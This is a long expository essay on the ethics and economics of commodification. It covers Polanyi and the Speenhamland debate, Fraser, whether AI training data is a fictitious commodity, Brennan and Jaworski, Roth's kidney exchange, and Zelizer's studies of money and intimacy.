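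Polanyi weakened this claim by adding that profit from exchange had never before been important in economic life. Clay tablets from Kanesh, in modern Turkey, show that Assyrian merchants traded tin and cloth for profit nearly four thousand years ago. Some anthropologists also objected that people without markets still have to choose how to use scarce time and goods. A Trobriand gardener who works harder for his sister's family is, in a sense, trading work for reputation. Polanyi himself says that meeting such obligations served people's own interests in the long run.

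The English evidence is more difficult to reconcile with Polanyi's account. Parliament regulated wages in 1563, which it would hardly have done if few people had worked for them. Modern economies are not wholly disembedded either. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that social ties still shape economic life more than economists' models suggest, for example when people find jobs through acquaintances. Embeddedness is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, and the nineteenth century as a less complete break than Polanyi thought.

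### The double movement in England

Polanyi describes nineteenth-century history as a double movement in which markets expanded and people responded with laws, unions and tariffs that limited what markets could do to labour, land and money. His account of labour begins with an attempt to stop a labour market from forming.

On 6 May 1795, when bread was very expensive, the magistrates of Berkshire met at an inn in Speenhamland and agreed to top up low wages out of local taxes. The amount depended on the price of bread and the size of the family. When a large loaf cost 1 shilling, a man with a wife and two children was to have a weekly income of 7 shillings and 6 pence. When the loaf cost 1 shilling and 6 pence, he was to have 9 shillings and 6 pence, so if he earned 6 shillings, the parish would pay the other 3 shillings and 6 pence.

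Polanyi thought the scheme ruined the people it was meant to help. If a farmer cut the wage from 6 shillings to 5, the parish made up the difference, so the farmer saved a shilling and the labourer's family lost nothing. But the labourer also gained nothing by working well. Polanyi believed that wages and productivity fell together until much of the countryside lived on relief. He suggested that the same subsidies might have raised wages if the laws of the time had not banned trade unions.

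The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 was supposed to end wage top-ups and require people who could work to enter a workhouse to get help. Polanyi says this created a competitive labour market, and that hardly any modern reform was more ruthless. New forms of protection began at almost the same time. A Factory Act of 1833 had already barred children under nine from most textile mills, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers there to ten hours a day. Unions won legal recognition in the 1870s. Landowners sought tariffs on imported grain, and central banks managed the money supply to protect businesses from sudden falls in prices.

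Polanyi thought these measures were necessary but stopped the market from regulating itself. By the early twentieth century workers had gained influence over governments while owners still controlled industry, and he argued that fascism grew out of the deadlock between them. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *A triple movement?*, points out that protection from markets took the form of the New Deal in the United States, Stalinism in Russia, fascism in much of Europe and, later, social democracy. Soviet citizens could not vote Stalin out of office as Americans could Roosevelt. Shielding people from the market is therefore not enough to justify a policy, because it also matters who controls the policy and whom it leaves out.

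### A complaint about the system

A spinner in 1840 might understand her job, have other offers and earn a good wage. The fairness objection would not apply to her, and the job need not degrade her. Polanyi could still object to the system that employs her. If the price of cotton falls on the other side of the world, the mill may close, and she and her neighbours will have to leave. No single sale of labour would have caused this. Polanyi credits the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen with seeing that factory workers might have more money than before and still be worse off, because they had lost their craft, their neighbourhood and their standing in it.

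For the same reason, Polanyi need not condemn her contract. A limit on hours, a union and support during unemployment would all make her less dependent on the price of cotton. These measures resemble Radin's incomplete commodification, though Radin wanted to protect the meaning of work to the worker and Polanyi wanted to stop the market from breaking up communities. Polanyi's theory is less useful for kidneys. They fit his definition of a fictitious commodity because nobody grows them for sale, but the economy does not depend on a steady supply of them.

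Hodgson complains that admirers quote Polanyi on the limits of markets but ignore his wish to abolish real markets. In the last chapter of *The Great Transformation* (1944), however, Polanyi expected markets to continue serving consumers and signalling changes in demand. Whatever he wanted, the case for restricting the labour market does not depend on abolishing markets for consumer goods.

### What Speenhamland really did

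Historians have since rejected most of Polanyi's account of Speenhamland. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers 2003) brings together four decades of this research. The bread scale was neither widespread nor permanent. One historian found that none of sixteen parishes studied in Berkshire itself used it up to 1834. Parishes that did adopt a scale were often responding to famine prices, and their spending fell again as soon as wheat became cheaper. A study of more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex found that spending rose and fell in much the same way with or without the scale.

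Farm work did not collapse either. English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men in agriculture grew by only about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831. Some of the increase came from ploughing more land, but even the most sceptical estimate Block and Somers cite shows output per worker holding steady or rising slightly. They also doubt that farmers could cut wages at will, because farmers competed for good workers, who could often walk to a job in the next parish. If they are right, a labour market of some kind existed well before 1834.

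The reform of 1834 was also less of a turning point. Boyer's *English Poor Laws* describes it as one of several changes to a system that kept helping the poor until 1948. There was a campaign against relief outside the workhouse as late as the 1870s, which suggests that the 1834 act had not ended such relief.

Polanyi had relied on older historians, who had relied on a Royal Commission report of 1834. The commissioners based it largely on stories from parish officials, mostly clergymen, and seldom questioned the poor. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole warned Polanyi in 1943 that he was making Speenhamland far more universal than it was, but the manuscript had already gone to the American publisher. When President Nixon was later considering an income guarantee for poor families, an aide who opposed it circulated extracts from Polanyi's chapter, and Nixon asked for an inquiry into whether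 the history was right.

Block and Somers blame rural poverty on the loss of village crafts, the enclosure of common land and the slump after 1815, which Britain worsened by returning to the gold standard at the pre-war value of the pound. Their explanation undermines Polanyi's story about wage subsidies but fits his general theory rather well, because they argue that labourers suffered from changes in the control of land and money and that poor relief partly protected them.

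### Who protects society?

The claim that society protects itself does not explain who acts or why they succeed. Even a river that everyone needs may stay dirty because nobody will pay to clean it. Polanyi thought a class gains influence when its interests overlap with those of other people. Landowners who wanted to keep their rents had a reason to defend the countryside, and workers who wanted shorter hours had a reason to defend family life. He rejected the liberal account in which selfish landowners, manufacturers and unions had wrecked a working market, and he thought Marxists also relied too heavily on class interest.

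That explains why a broad coalition is possible, but not why one forms. Fraser, speaking in 2012 after the financial crisis, thought markets were doing the kind of damage Polanyi described but saw no comparable movement against them. She suggested several reasons, including weaker unions and governments that had lost control over their economies. Roosevelt, by contrast, took the dollar off gold almost as soon as he entered office, which left him free to pay for the New Deal. So for damage from markets to lead to protection, people also need organisations that can make demands and a state that can meet them.

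Fraser's main revision is to add a third force, emancipation, to Polanyi's double movement, making it a triple one. Many welfare states assumed that a husband would earn a "family wage" and that his wife would depend on it, and this form of protection helped keep wives who wanted jobs out of the labour market. In *Why Two Karls are Better than One* (Fraser, 2017), she adds that Polanyi's scheme has no proper place for the struggles against slavery and colonial rule. Abolitionists opposed a social order that stopped people from disposing of their own labour, but that did not make them supporters of unregulated markets. In Fraser's scheme, supporters of emancipation may side with either free markets or protection against the other. She thinks that since the 1970s they have too often sided with free markets.

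She also changes the idea of a fictitious commodity, focusing on the things a market economy depends on but cannot supply for itself, such as a habitable environment, stable money and the mostly unpaid care that raises future workers. If markets use these up, the economy damages its own foundations. This version avoids the problem of the knitted jumper, since it no longer matters why somebody made a thing. It is also easier to test, for instance by asking whether working hours leave parents enough time to bring up children.

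Fraser still finds a gap in Polanyi's account, because he does not explain why markets keep expanding. She takes her explanation from Marx, who held that capital must constantly seek to grow.

### Is data a fourth case?

Some writers want to add data to Polanyi's list of fictitious commodities. *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, an essay from the think tank TNI, applies his concept to the data economy, and *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation* (2026), an essay in the magazine Cosmonaut, calls data the fourth fictitious commodity. Much personal data fits his definition because it was not produced for sale. Someone who asks an online forum how to mend a boiler, for example, is trying to heat their house. *The Market in the Model* (2026) similarly argues that the conversations and pictures used to train AI image generators had a social value to the people who shared them.

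Companies have often taken this material without asking. According to the OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), large datasets such as LAION-5B came from copying web pages, frequently without consent or payment. A market has since developed alongside the copying. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) documents deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds that most paid the original creators nothing, although the largest deals in the industry run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

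Data is less comparable to labour and land in the harm done by trading it. A forum post can still help the next person with a cold house after a company has copied it, whereas a worker cannot get back a day in the mill. On Fraser's version, data would be a fourth case if the trade in it destroyed the sharing it depends on. There are some hints of this. The OECD describes lawsuits and technical barriers against copying, which look like a small double movement, and industry leaders warn of "peak data". But a shortage could also mean that companies have used most of the good material without discouraging anyone from producing more.

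Some training data is not a fictitious commodity in Polanyi's sense, because people produce it for sale. Companies commission some of this material, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list commissioning among five ways of pricing data. Other data never reaches a market, because a platform can keep it and earn money from using it. *Data and AI mystification* (2025) argues that platforms exploit uncertainty about who owns user data to turn that data into financial capital, which makes it more like an asset than a good for sale. Bolaño and Zanghelini (2025), in *Data Economy*, criticise the broader idea that the data economy is a new phase of capitalism. Talk of a second great transformation partly depends on that idea.

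The proposed remedies differ in the same way as objections to other markets. Graziul and Danton (2026), in *The Commodification of Sensitive Open Data*, want the law to recognise people's economic rights in data that governments collect from them and companies exploit. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for institutions that limit the harvesting. Economic rights would help people who object that companies take their data for nothing, but if those rights led to payment for each person's data, they would also make the data more of a commodity. Limits on harvesting are closer to what Polanyi meant by protection. For AI training, individual payments might be small, since *The Market in the Model* observes that no single item in the data has financial value of its own.

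## The case for allowing sales: Brennan, Jaworski and Roth

In *Markets without Limits*, the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. This claim is about what people may sell, not how freely they may sell it. In the chapter *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, they point out that someone could consistently want everything to be for sale and want the state to regulate every transaction. They are also mostly asking whether a sale is wrong, not whether it should be illegal. Brennan and Jaworski could therefore accept all of Polanyi's proposed legal limits on what markets could do to workers and land, and still think that Walzer, Anderson and Sandel are wrong.

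### Goods that nobody may have

Selling slaves and killing for hire don't count against the thesis, because owning a person and committing murder are wrong whether or not money changes hands. Nobody may give a slave away, and a murder committed as a favour to a friend is still murder. Brennan and Jaworski compare a critic who cites such examples to someone who notices that it is wrong to lie while wearing a hat, and writes a book about the moral limits of hats. They also allow that special circumstances can make it wrong to sell something that is normally fine to sell, such as a baseball bat to a man in a murderous rage.

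In their Cato Unbound essay, Brennan and Jaworski say that to prove them wrong, a critic must find something that people may have or give away but may not sell, and must raise an objection that applies to every possible way of selling it. Kidneys seem to meet the first condition. But if the objection is that sellers are desperate, a hospital could buy only from people who are comfortably off, and if it is that sellers are ignorant, the hospital could inform them. Brennan and Jaworski answer Anderson on surrogacy in the same way. She objects to the brokers and to contracts that leave mothers heartbroken, so they would get rid of the brokers and rewrite the contracts. She also suspects that surrogates accept low fees out of sympathy for the couple. They reply that professors probably accept lower salaries because they care about their students, and that nobody thinks it wrong to hire professors.

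The second condition is hard for a critic to meet. Someone deciding how to vote on a kidney bill wants to know about the market their own government would run, and learning that a better one is conceivable is not much help. Since Satz also thinks that regulation can make a kidney market more acceptable, she and Brennan and Jaworski may disagree less about the principle than about what regulation can achieve.

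Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, adds that the challenge is about the wrong kind of market. He distinguishes an incidental market, such as a one-off purchase at a garage sale, from a pervasive one, in which laws and institutions organise the regular buying and selling of a good. Suppose terrorists will blow up a city unless a willing woman sells them her services as a surrogate. Anderson could permit that sale and still oppose a surrogacy industry. Agmon drew a similar line between commodification and marketization, and Rondel is right that most critics are worried about pervasive markets.

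Votes are probably the hardest case for the thesis. A citizen may vote for a candidate for nothing, so the thesis seems to imply that she may do it for $50. Ilya Somin agrees with most of what Brennan and Jaworski say, but in his reply at Cato Unbound he made an exception for votes, because buyers would mostly be pursuing their own interests at the expense of representative government. Brennan himself, as Sparks describes his position in *Can't Buy Me Love*, objects to the sale unless both buyer and seller have good reason to believe that the candidate would serve the common good. That condition saves the thesis as a claim about individual sales, but it gives a legislature little reason to legalise vote-buying, since no official could check whether it was met.

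### Changing what a sale means

The semiotic objection is that a sale expresses disrespect however fair its terms, so it is harder to answer by redesigning the market. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan distinguishes three versions. Buying a thing may show that the buyer regards it as a mere tool, it may send a disrespectful message whatever the buyer thinks, or it may bring money into a relationship where money signals distance.

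Brennan and Jaworski reply that the meaning of money varies between cultures. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, a husband is supposed to give his wife money after sex, and it is disrespectful if he doesn't. So people can ask whether the meaning they attach to a payment does any good. Many people once thought that life insurance expressed a wish to profit from a death, and a society that kept this view would have left more widows and orphans to live on charity. Brennan and Jaworski argue that if a market in kidneys would save thousands of lives, and its only fault is that Americans think it treats the body as meat, then Americans should change their minds about what the sale means.

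Brennan thinks people who cannot change their culture's code may ignore it and take part in the market anyway, and that they would be justified, not merely excused. According to the review of *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brennan and Jaworski regard following such a code as a kind of politeness, which matters less when lives are at stake.

This argument works only if the market has no other fault. Brennan imagines a kidney trade that makes patients healthier and poor people richer, and exploits nobody. The sellers in Pakistan and Chennai fared much worse, so the argument doesn't justify the markets they sold in.

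Brennan and Jaworski's argument also doesn't address objections that the message leads to some further wrong. David Dick argues in *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* that these are the objections critics actually make. *Satz and Semiotics* (2019) likewise denies that Satz holds the view Brennan and Jaworski attribute to her. Satz's main worry about prostitution is that it encourages attitudes that lower the standing of women as a class. That would harm women, including those who never sell sex, and telling them to read the message differently would be a poor answer.

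### Codes that are useful, and meanings that may not be optional

*A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets* (Jonker 2026) distinguishes two senses of "meaning". Smoke on the horizon means fire because fire causes smoke. It may also mean war, if two villages have agreed to use it as a signal. Sandel says that bets on a stranger's death express a dehumanising attitude. If he means that the bets are evidence of such an attitude, or produce it, then his real objection is to the attitude, and he needs to show that betting and the attitude reliably go together. If he means that the bets stand for disrespect by convention, then people could in principle change the convention.

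Jonker concludes that reflection alone cannot justify condemning a market for its meaning. But he is more cautious than Brennan and Jaworski, who think that changing the conventions that give markets their meaning will usually be worth the trouble. Some conventions are very hard to change. He says that people could stop associating the swastika with the Nazis, but that this might require mass amnesia.

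One reason to keep a code is that people learn things from it. Barry Maguire and Brookes Brown argue in *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion* that unpaid behaviour works as a signal when people care for one another, express esteem or vouch for something. If a rich man's daughter pays people to attend his funeral, for instance, the other guests can't tell who is grieving. Jonker replies that if paid mourning became common, people would find new ways to show their sincerity. They might choose a funeral host who had no reason to pay the guests.

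They might, but it would take effort, and in the meantime some mourners would not be believed. Brennan and Jaworski have to count this as a harm, since they want to judge codes by their consequences. The harm is likely to be large for references, praise and condolences, which are worth little to anyone who can't trust the motive behind them. It is much smaller for kidneys, which work whatever the donor's motive was.

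Sparks thinks that buying something expresses a preference for it over the alternatives, and that this part of a purchase's meaning is not a matter of convention. Some goods also have a version that money can't buy. Brennan and Jaworski, for example, sold acknowledgements in their own book to show how comfortable they were with markets, but Sparks would want an acknowledgement only if his comments had earned it. A reader who could have earned one but paid instead has shown that she prefers the bought kind, and no change in the culture would alter that.

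It is hard to say which thing the buyer prefers to which. A man who pays for sex may know nobody who would sleep with him for love, and a musician may buy followers online because nobody will hear the songs otherwise. Sparks concedes that such people do not necessarily undervalue love or admiration, so he bases his case on votes. He argues that a voter who sells a vote can no longer give it, and that a society that allows the trade shows too little regard for voters' real approval.

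Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, answers that if a purchase is evidence of a regrettable attitude, the objection is to the attitude and is not semiotic. Sparks could accept that the objection is not semiotic without losing much. But if a purchase is only evidence, its weight depends on the buyer's circumstances, so it is a weak basis for a general rule about anything except votes.

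Rondel objects that Brennan and Jaworski study the meaning of money and neglect the meaning of the goods. The good a Merina husband pays for may differ from the one a Westerner has in mind when she says that respectful sex is not for sale. If selling a good turns it into a different good, nobody can say that the market supplies the original more efficiently. This is a serious problem for a market in Nobel Prizes but, as Sandel accepts, not for one in kidneys.

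He also imagines a book called *Lotteries Without Limits*, which would argue that people could get used to distributing anything by lot, even sexual partners. The parody is less damaging than it looks, because a lottery that assigned people partners against their will would be wrong for lack of consent, whatever it expressed. If everyone had agreed to enter, it is not obvious that the lottery would be wrong.

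### Compared with what?

Critics and defenders of a market both tend to judge it by its sales. In *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, Luke Semrau argues that this cannot settle whether the market should exist. He asks only that a theory never recommend something that makes matters worse by the theory's own standard. Suppose that closing the market in sex would lead to a boom in sex robots, and that the robots would do even more damage to the idea of sex as a shared gift. Someone who shares Anderson's values should then leave the market open, even if every sale in it conflicts with those values. In another of his examples, opening a market in apples lowers everyone's well-being from 10 to 2, so the market should close even if there is nothing wrong with any of the sales.

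Semrau argues that even if selling a kidney does a person more harm than good, a ban protects that person only if what they do instead is less harmful. A debtor who can't sell a kidney may turn to crime or more dangerous work, or start to see their children as a source of income. But Semrau admits that nobody knows what would-be sellers do instead, so his argument removes a reason for banning the trade but doesn't show that it should be allowed.

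Satz already accepts that banning a harmful market may make things worse. Semrau objects that her theory then doesn't settle what to do, which seems fair. He is less persuasive against Brennan and Jaworski. They were mostly asking whether the individual seller does wrong, and the woman who sells apples in his example may be doing nothing wrong even if the state ought to close the market.

### Repugnance as a fact to design around

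Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2012 for his work on market design, has spent less time asking whether people are right to object to a sale. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007), he treats their objections as a fact about the world, like the state of technology. He calls a transaction repugnant if the parties want to make it but others think they should not be allowed to. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent to stop restaurants from serving horsemeat. The law has little to do with protecting horses, since Californians may still kill them and may apparently still sell the meat as pet food.

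Roth finds repugnance hard to predict. Companies treat a kickback from a supplier to a purchasing agent as corruption, but let employees keep the air miles from flights the company paid for. Many places ban dwarf tossing, in which a large person throws a small one, often in a bar, but wife carrying, a race in which men carry women over an obstacle course, has a world championship in Finland. When French towns banned dwarf tossing, a man who had made his living from it took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He said there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee decided in 2002 that France could ban the practice to protect public order and human dignity.

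Views also change, though often slowly. Many Christians once condemned lending at interest. Poor Europeans used to pay for their passage to America by selling years of their labour, an arrangement that American courts now forbid.

Brennan and Jaworski would tell people to get over their distaste for kidney sales. Roth compares that distaste to the obstacles that stop surgeons from using pig kidneys, and in 2007 he would not guess which would be overcome first. Meanwhile, he looked for a publicly acceptable way to arrange more transplants.

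### How kidney exchange works

Suppose Ana wants to give a kidney to her husband Ben, but her blood type is A and his is B, so his body would reject it. In another town, Carl, who is type B, has the same problem with his sister Dina, who is type A. If Ana gives her kidney to Dina and Carl gives his to Ben, both patients get a compatible transplant and no money changes hands.

It is hard to find two pairs that can exchange donors. A hospital that knows of ten incompatible pairs may find no match among them, while a national register would find many. Roth and his colleagues Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver helped design a system for New England that searched for such matches. In 2007 Roth thought exchange on a national scale might allow several thousand more transplants a year. It could not end the shortage, because most of its direct benefits go to patients who already have a willing donor.

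Doctors accepted kidney exchange far more readily than payment. In 2006 one issue of the American Journal of Transplantation published both an article by Roth and his colleagues about a new form of exchange and a separate proposal to give donors insurance, lost wages and $5,000 for pain and suffering. An editorial in the same issue attacked the payment because it might coerce the poor. Roth reports no such reaction to the exchange. By March 2007 both houses of Congress had passed bills stating that exchange did not break the 1984 law against buying organs.

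The difference may not be one of principle. Ana gives up her kidney on condition that her husband gets one, which is barter, and Agmon would count it as commodification. Pope John Paul II said in 2000 that treating organs as "items of exchange or trade" was morally unacceptable, and read literally, that covers Ana and Carl. A critic such as Satz can still accept exchange on grounds of fairness, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks organs should only be gifts.

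People can find an exchange repugnant even when no money is involved. In Boston, children had priority at a school that an older sibling already attended. Roth and his colleagues proposed a system that would have let two families in effect trade their priorities when each preferred the school where the other had priority. Both families would have gained, but the city rejected the idea because it thought families should not trade sibling priority.

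### When bans fail

A ban does not always stop a trade. In the 1820s, British law let anatomy schools dissect only the bodies of executed murderers. There were too few of these, so the schools relied on "resurrection men" who supplied corpses illegally. The Anatomy Act of 1832 widened the legal supply. Roth thinks of kidney donation under today's laws as a market in which the only legal price is zero, which gives desperate patients a reason to buy kidneys abroad.

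In *Moral Economics*, published in May 2026, Roth asks why some bans work much better than others. American law punishes both drug dealers and hired killers severely. In some years more than 100,000 Americans have died of overdoses, but contract killing is so rare that the national crime statistics don't list it. Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* attributes the difference to demand, since drug users want the drugs and nobody wants to be murdered. Roth (2026), in a summary of the book, also stresses how other people react. If you told a friend that you wanted to buy heroin, the friend would probably not call the police. If you said you were looking for a killer, the friend might, and the person you tried to hire would be an undercover detective.

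On this account, a ban works best when most people already agree with it and will help to enforce it. A ban that some people evade may still be useful. Roth accepts that bans on prostitution and abortion raised barriers to both without eliminating either. He also notes that tobacco and alcohol, which are legal, each kill more people than drug overdoses do. He takes this to show that a society can learn to live with a legal market in something harmful, but it could equally be a reason to fear legalising heroin. Roth doesn't claim to know the right drug policy. Some experiments with decriminalisation made cities less pleasant to live in, and he wants more experiments.

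Bans can also move payment to another country. Many countries forbid paying people for blood plasma, which is used to make medicines. Almost none of them collect enough from volunteers, so they buy plasma products from the United States, where companies pay donors. Many of their patients therefore depend on Americans who sold their plasma, though citizens may feel that their country's blood supply rests on gifts.

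### What Roth leaves to moral argument

Roth told Stanford, "We can't resolve these challenges using moral argumentation". Evidence alone will not resolve them either. It may show how many people die because of a ban on kidney sales and how many poor people the ban spares an operation they would regret, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh these effects against each other. Roth says moral intuitions matter but are not enough by themselves.

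Roth's definition of repugnance covers objections of very different merit. It applies both to people who would stop two men from marrying and to people who would stop a poor man from selling himself into servitude, because in each case the parties are willing and outsiders object. Anyone who thinks only the second group is right needs an argument about freedom or equality, and market designers have no special expertise in making one.

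At the end of his 2007 discussion of the arguments for kidney sales, Roth asked readers who find them convincing to consider that most of these arguments would also let a willing and well-informed adult sell an eye, an arm or even a heart. A supporter of kidney sales can answer that most people live well with one kidney, while selling a heart would kill the seller. To rule out selling an arm, the supporter has to say how much harm people may accept for money. Satz tried to answer that question, but Roth does not.

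## Zelizer on mixing money and intimacy

Brennan and Jaworski used the example of the Merina husband to argue that the meaning of a payment is a convention. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer has spent much of her career studying how Americans settle such conventions at home, and what courts do when families cannot agree. In *The Purchase of Intimacy*, Zelizer (2005) points out that people mix money with close relationships all the time. Parents pay nannies and help their children with a first mortgage, migrants send wages home, and divorced people pay alimony.

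Zelizer counts a relationship as intimate if it depends on knowledge or attention that outsiders do not get. That covers spouses, siblings, a therapist and a patient, and to some extent the janitor who sees what a household throws away.

### Three pictures

Zelizer uses the term "hostile worlds" for the common view that money and intimacy belong to separate spheres and that each corrupts the other when they mix. On this view, payment turns care into a self-interested service, and affection leads a boss to promote a lover. She cites Walzer's remarks on love and sex as an example, which is a little unfair to him. He said that money could not buy love, which is consistent with a couple sharing a mortgage.

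Other writers think a single principle explains both worlds, and Zelizer calls these "nothing but" views. For some economists, intimacy is nothing but trade. David Friedman describes a long-married couple as two parties who have each invested heavily in getting along and are now stuck with each other, much like two firms with no alternative supplier. Others treat intimacy as nothing but culture, a script that people act out. A third group sees only power. Kathleen Barry, for example, thinks men's coercion of women lies behind both prostitution and unpaid sex, so she doesn't see payment as the real problem.

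Zelizer thinks that each of these views is partly right, but that none explains why people accept one payment and take offence at another. Her own view, "connected lives", is that people constantly combine money with intimacy and work hard to find payments that suit each relationship.

### Relational work

She calls this effort relational work. It includes distinguishing one relationship from others that resemble it, deciding which transactions belong to it and in what form, and renegotiating all this when circumstances change.

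Zelizer uses the example of a hundred-dollar bill. Suppose Nora hands one to Theo. If he has just served her dinner, it is a tip, and she chose the amount. If he is her teenage son, it may be his monthly allowance, and she may feel entitled to ask what he spends it on. If he has painted her fence, it is a wage, and he can complain if they had agreed on $120. If it is his birthday, it is a gift, and he owes her thanks but has no right to complain about the amount. Zelizer finds that when people quarrel over such a payment, they argue surprisingly often about which kind it was.

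People work hardest to distinguish two relationships when they are easy to confuse and the confusion would be harmful. Dating couples, for instance, take care that a gift does not look like payment for sex.

One of Zelizer's best examples comes from an American legal guide for psychotherapists. It warns them against bartering their services for goods and against offering free or discounted treatment, because these arrangements blur the therapist's relationship to the patient. In this case an ordinary cash fee protects the relationship better than a swap does, even though a swap may seem less commercial than a sale, as Agmon suggested.

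### Lovers and carers in court

Patricia McAneney died in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. She had lived with her partner, Margaret Cruz, for almost twenty years, but the federal compensation fund paid her brother. After Cruz described their life together, the fund roughly doubled the award to about half a million dollars because two people had shared the household, but it paid the extra money to the brother as well. Cruz sued him for at least $253,000. To prove the relationship, she listed a mortgage, joint credit cards, a shared investment fund and life insurance policies that named each other. In 2004 a New York judge found that she should receive some of the money, but put off deciding how much. These financial ties were some of the best evidence that the relationship existed, although on the hostile worlds view they should have weakened it.

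Zelizer compares this case with one from Louisiana in the 1840s. Samuel Miller, a planter, lived with Patsy, whom he held as a slave. When he fell ill, he sold his land and slaves for nine promissory notes of $3,000 each, arranged for Patsy's freedom and gave her the notes. After his death she sold them to a former neighbour, and Miller's heirs claimed them. Under Louisiana law a wife could have received any such gift, a concubine only a limited share, and a slave nothing. A jury accepted that Patsy had been free when she got the notes. The state's supreme court reversed the verdict in 1847 and gave the notes to the heirs.

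Tax law raises the same question, because a payment for sex is taxable income and a gift between lovers is not. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Lynnette Harris and Leigh Ann Conley* (1991), twin sisters were charged with evading income tax on more than half a million dollars that each had received from a wealthy widower. They replied that the money was a gift. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Lynnette Harris and Leigh Ann Conley*, their convictions could not stand because the law was too unclear for anyone to break it wilfully.

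Sometimes the parties disagree about what kind of relationship they had. Lazarus (2009), in *The family is priceless*, recounts a case from Zelizer's book in which a woman sued her divorce lawyer for taking advantage of his position to have sex with her. The court held that he was her lawyer, not simply her lover, and that sex was not a proper payment for legal work.

Disputes about care are often harder, since the carer may never have asked for money. In Credit Slips' *Intimate Debts* (2006), Zelizer asks whether a daughter who nurses her father for years should inherit more than a brother who seldom visits. By contrast, when a second wife nurses an elderly husband, his children may accuse her of doing it for the inheritance.

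### Different dollars in the same house

Economists usually treat money as fungible: any dollar can replace any other. Morduch (2015), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, describes how Zelizer's 1994 book challenges this idea. People earmark money, setting it aside for particular uses or people according to where it came from.

Zelizer's main evidence comes from American households between 1870 and 1930. A middle-class wife without her own income had to ask her husband for money each time she needed it, and some wives took it from their husbands' pockets instead. In 1905 a Mrs Schultz sued her husband after a rat trap in his jacket injured her fingers. She lost because the court thought a husband could protect his pockets. Wives campaigned for a regular allowance so that they would not have to beg. By the 1920s, Lazarus reports, many had come to see the allowance itself as a mark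 of dependence and wanted a joint account.

Zelizer (2017) gives more recent evidence in *A Dollar Is a Dollar Is Not a Dollar* that low-income American families treat their annual tax credit refund differently from wages or welfare. They use it to pay debts, save and buy treats for their children, and they find it more dignified than other government help. But the refund arrives all at once, which makes it better suited to debts and family trips whatever it means to the families. Zelizer also cites studies in which mothers spend more of the household's income on children than fathers do. That may show only that mothers and fathers want different things. The quarrels over allowances are better evidence for her view, because a joint account could give a wife a different standing in the marriage even if she spent no more than before.

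### How children became priceless

In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), Zelizer traced a change in how Americans valued their children. In 1870 about one child in eight had a paid job, and working-class families relied on the wages. By the 1930s most children earned nothing, and their parents valued them only for emotional reasons.

Damages for a child's death rose as children's earnings disappeared, though courts were slow to adjust. In 1896 a court ruled that a railway company that had caused the death of a two-year-old in Georgia owed the parents nothing, because a child of that age earned nothing. In another case that year, a jury awarded $5,000 to the father of a boy who had been run over, but the judge threw out the award, to public outrage. *The Emotional Economy of Parenting* (2026) notes that courts later began to compensate parents for their "mental pain and anguish". In 1979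 a clinic had to pay $750,000 for the death of a three-year-old.

Life insurance for children went through a similar change. The Prudential began selling it in 1875, and a policy on a child of eight or nine cost more than one on a baby. Child-protection groups were horrified at putting a price on a child's death. But poor families often had to bury a child in a common grave, and Zelizer argues that they bought the policies to pay for a proper funeral. Millions signed up, and many households put only the rent ahead of the premiums.

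As fewer children died, companies sold children's life insurance as savings for the child's future. The policies are a poor way to save. A writer in Slate (2016) calculated that a New York parent who insured a three-year-old with Gerber would have paid $1,299.60 by the time the child was 18, for a policy then worth $705.60 in cash. The writer suspected that parents bought such policies partly to show love.

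Adoption is closer to an actual sale. In the 1870s a mother who could not keep her baby might pay a "baby farmer" to take it. Fifty years later, couples were paying thousands of dollars on the black market for a baby, and more for one with dimples and curly hair.

This history partly supports Radin's fears about baby-selling, since buyers did put a price on looks. It fits less well with her domino theory, which holds that a market in babies might make it impossible for other parents to see their own children as priceless. Americans came to see children as priceless during the same decades the black market grew. But that market was illegal and fairly small, so an open one might have had more influence.

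The value of children may since have changed again. Bandelj and Spiegel (2022), in *Pricing the priceless child 2.0*, argue that Americans now treat children as investments in human capital, meaning skills that raise later earnings. In 1981, 12 percent of American children aged nine to twelve reported paid work in a typical week, and by 2003 almost none did. Children also helped less with housework, while families and governments spent more on schooling. Bandelj extends the argument in a book, *Overinvested*, described in Bloomberg's *Why parenting now feels like an investment strategy* (2026). Radin would probably recognise this as commodification without a sale. But figures on spending and study time do not show how parents think of their children, since a mother may pay for piano lessons as an investment or because her daughter likes the piano.

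### What remains of the corruption objection

Zelizer's evidence refutes the view that money always degrades a close relationship. It is weaker against the view of Sandel, whom she criticises by name in her 2017 essay. She quotes his statement that putting a price on good things "can corrupt them" and replies that corruption is not inevitable. Sandel can agree, since he objects to particular sales. Zelizer herself accepts that some uses of money corrupt and exploit people.

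Many of Zelizer's examples are not sales. A parent who pays an allowance or leaves a bequest is not buying anything, so someone who opposes paid surrogacy has no reason to object to either. Therapy and paid childcare are more relevant, because the client does buy personal attention and the relationship can still be a good one. Radin had already accounted for such work with her idea of incomplete commodification.

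Zelizer's cases also cannot show how often payment harms a relationship. She chose well-documented disputes and says that they are not a representative sample. Couples who go to court have usually fallen out already, and couples who manage their money without conflict leave few records.

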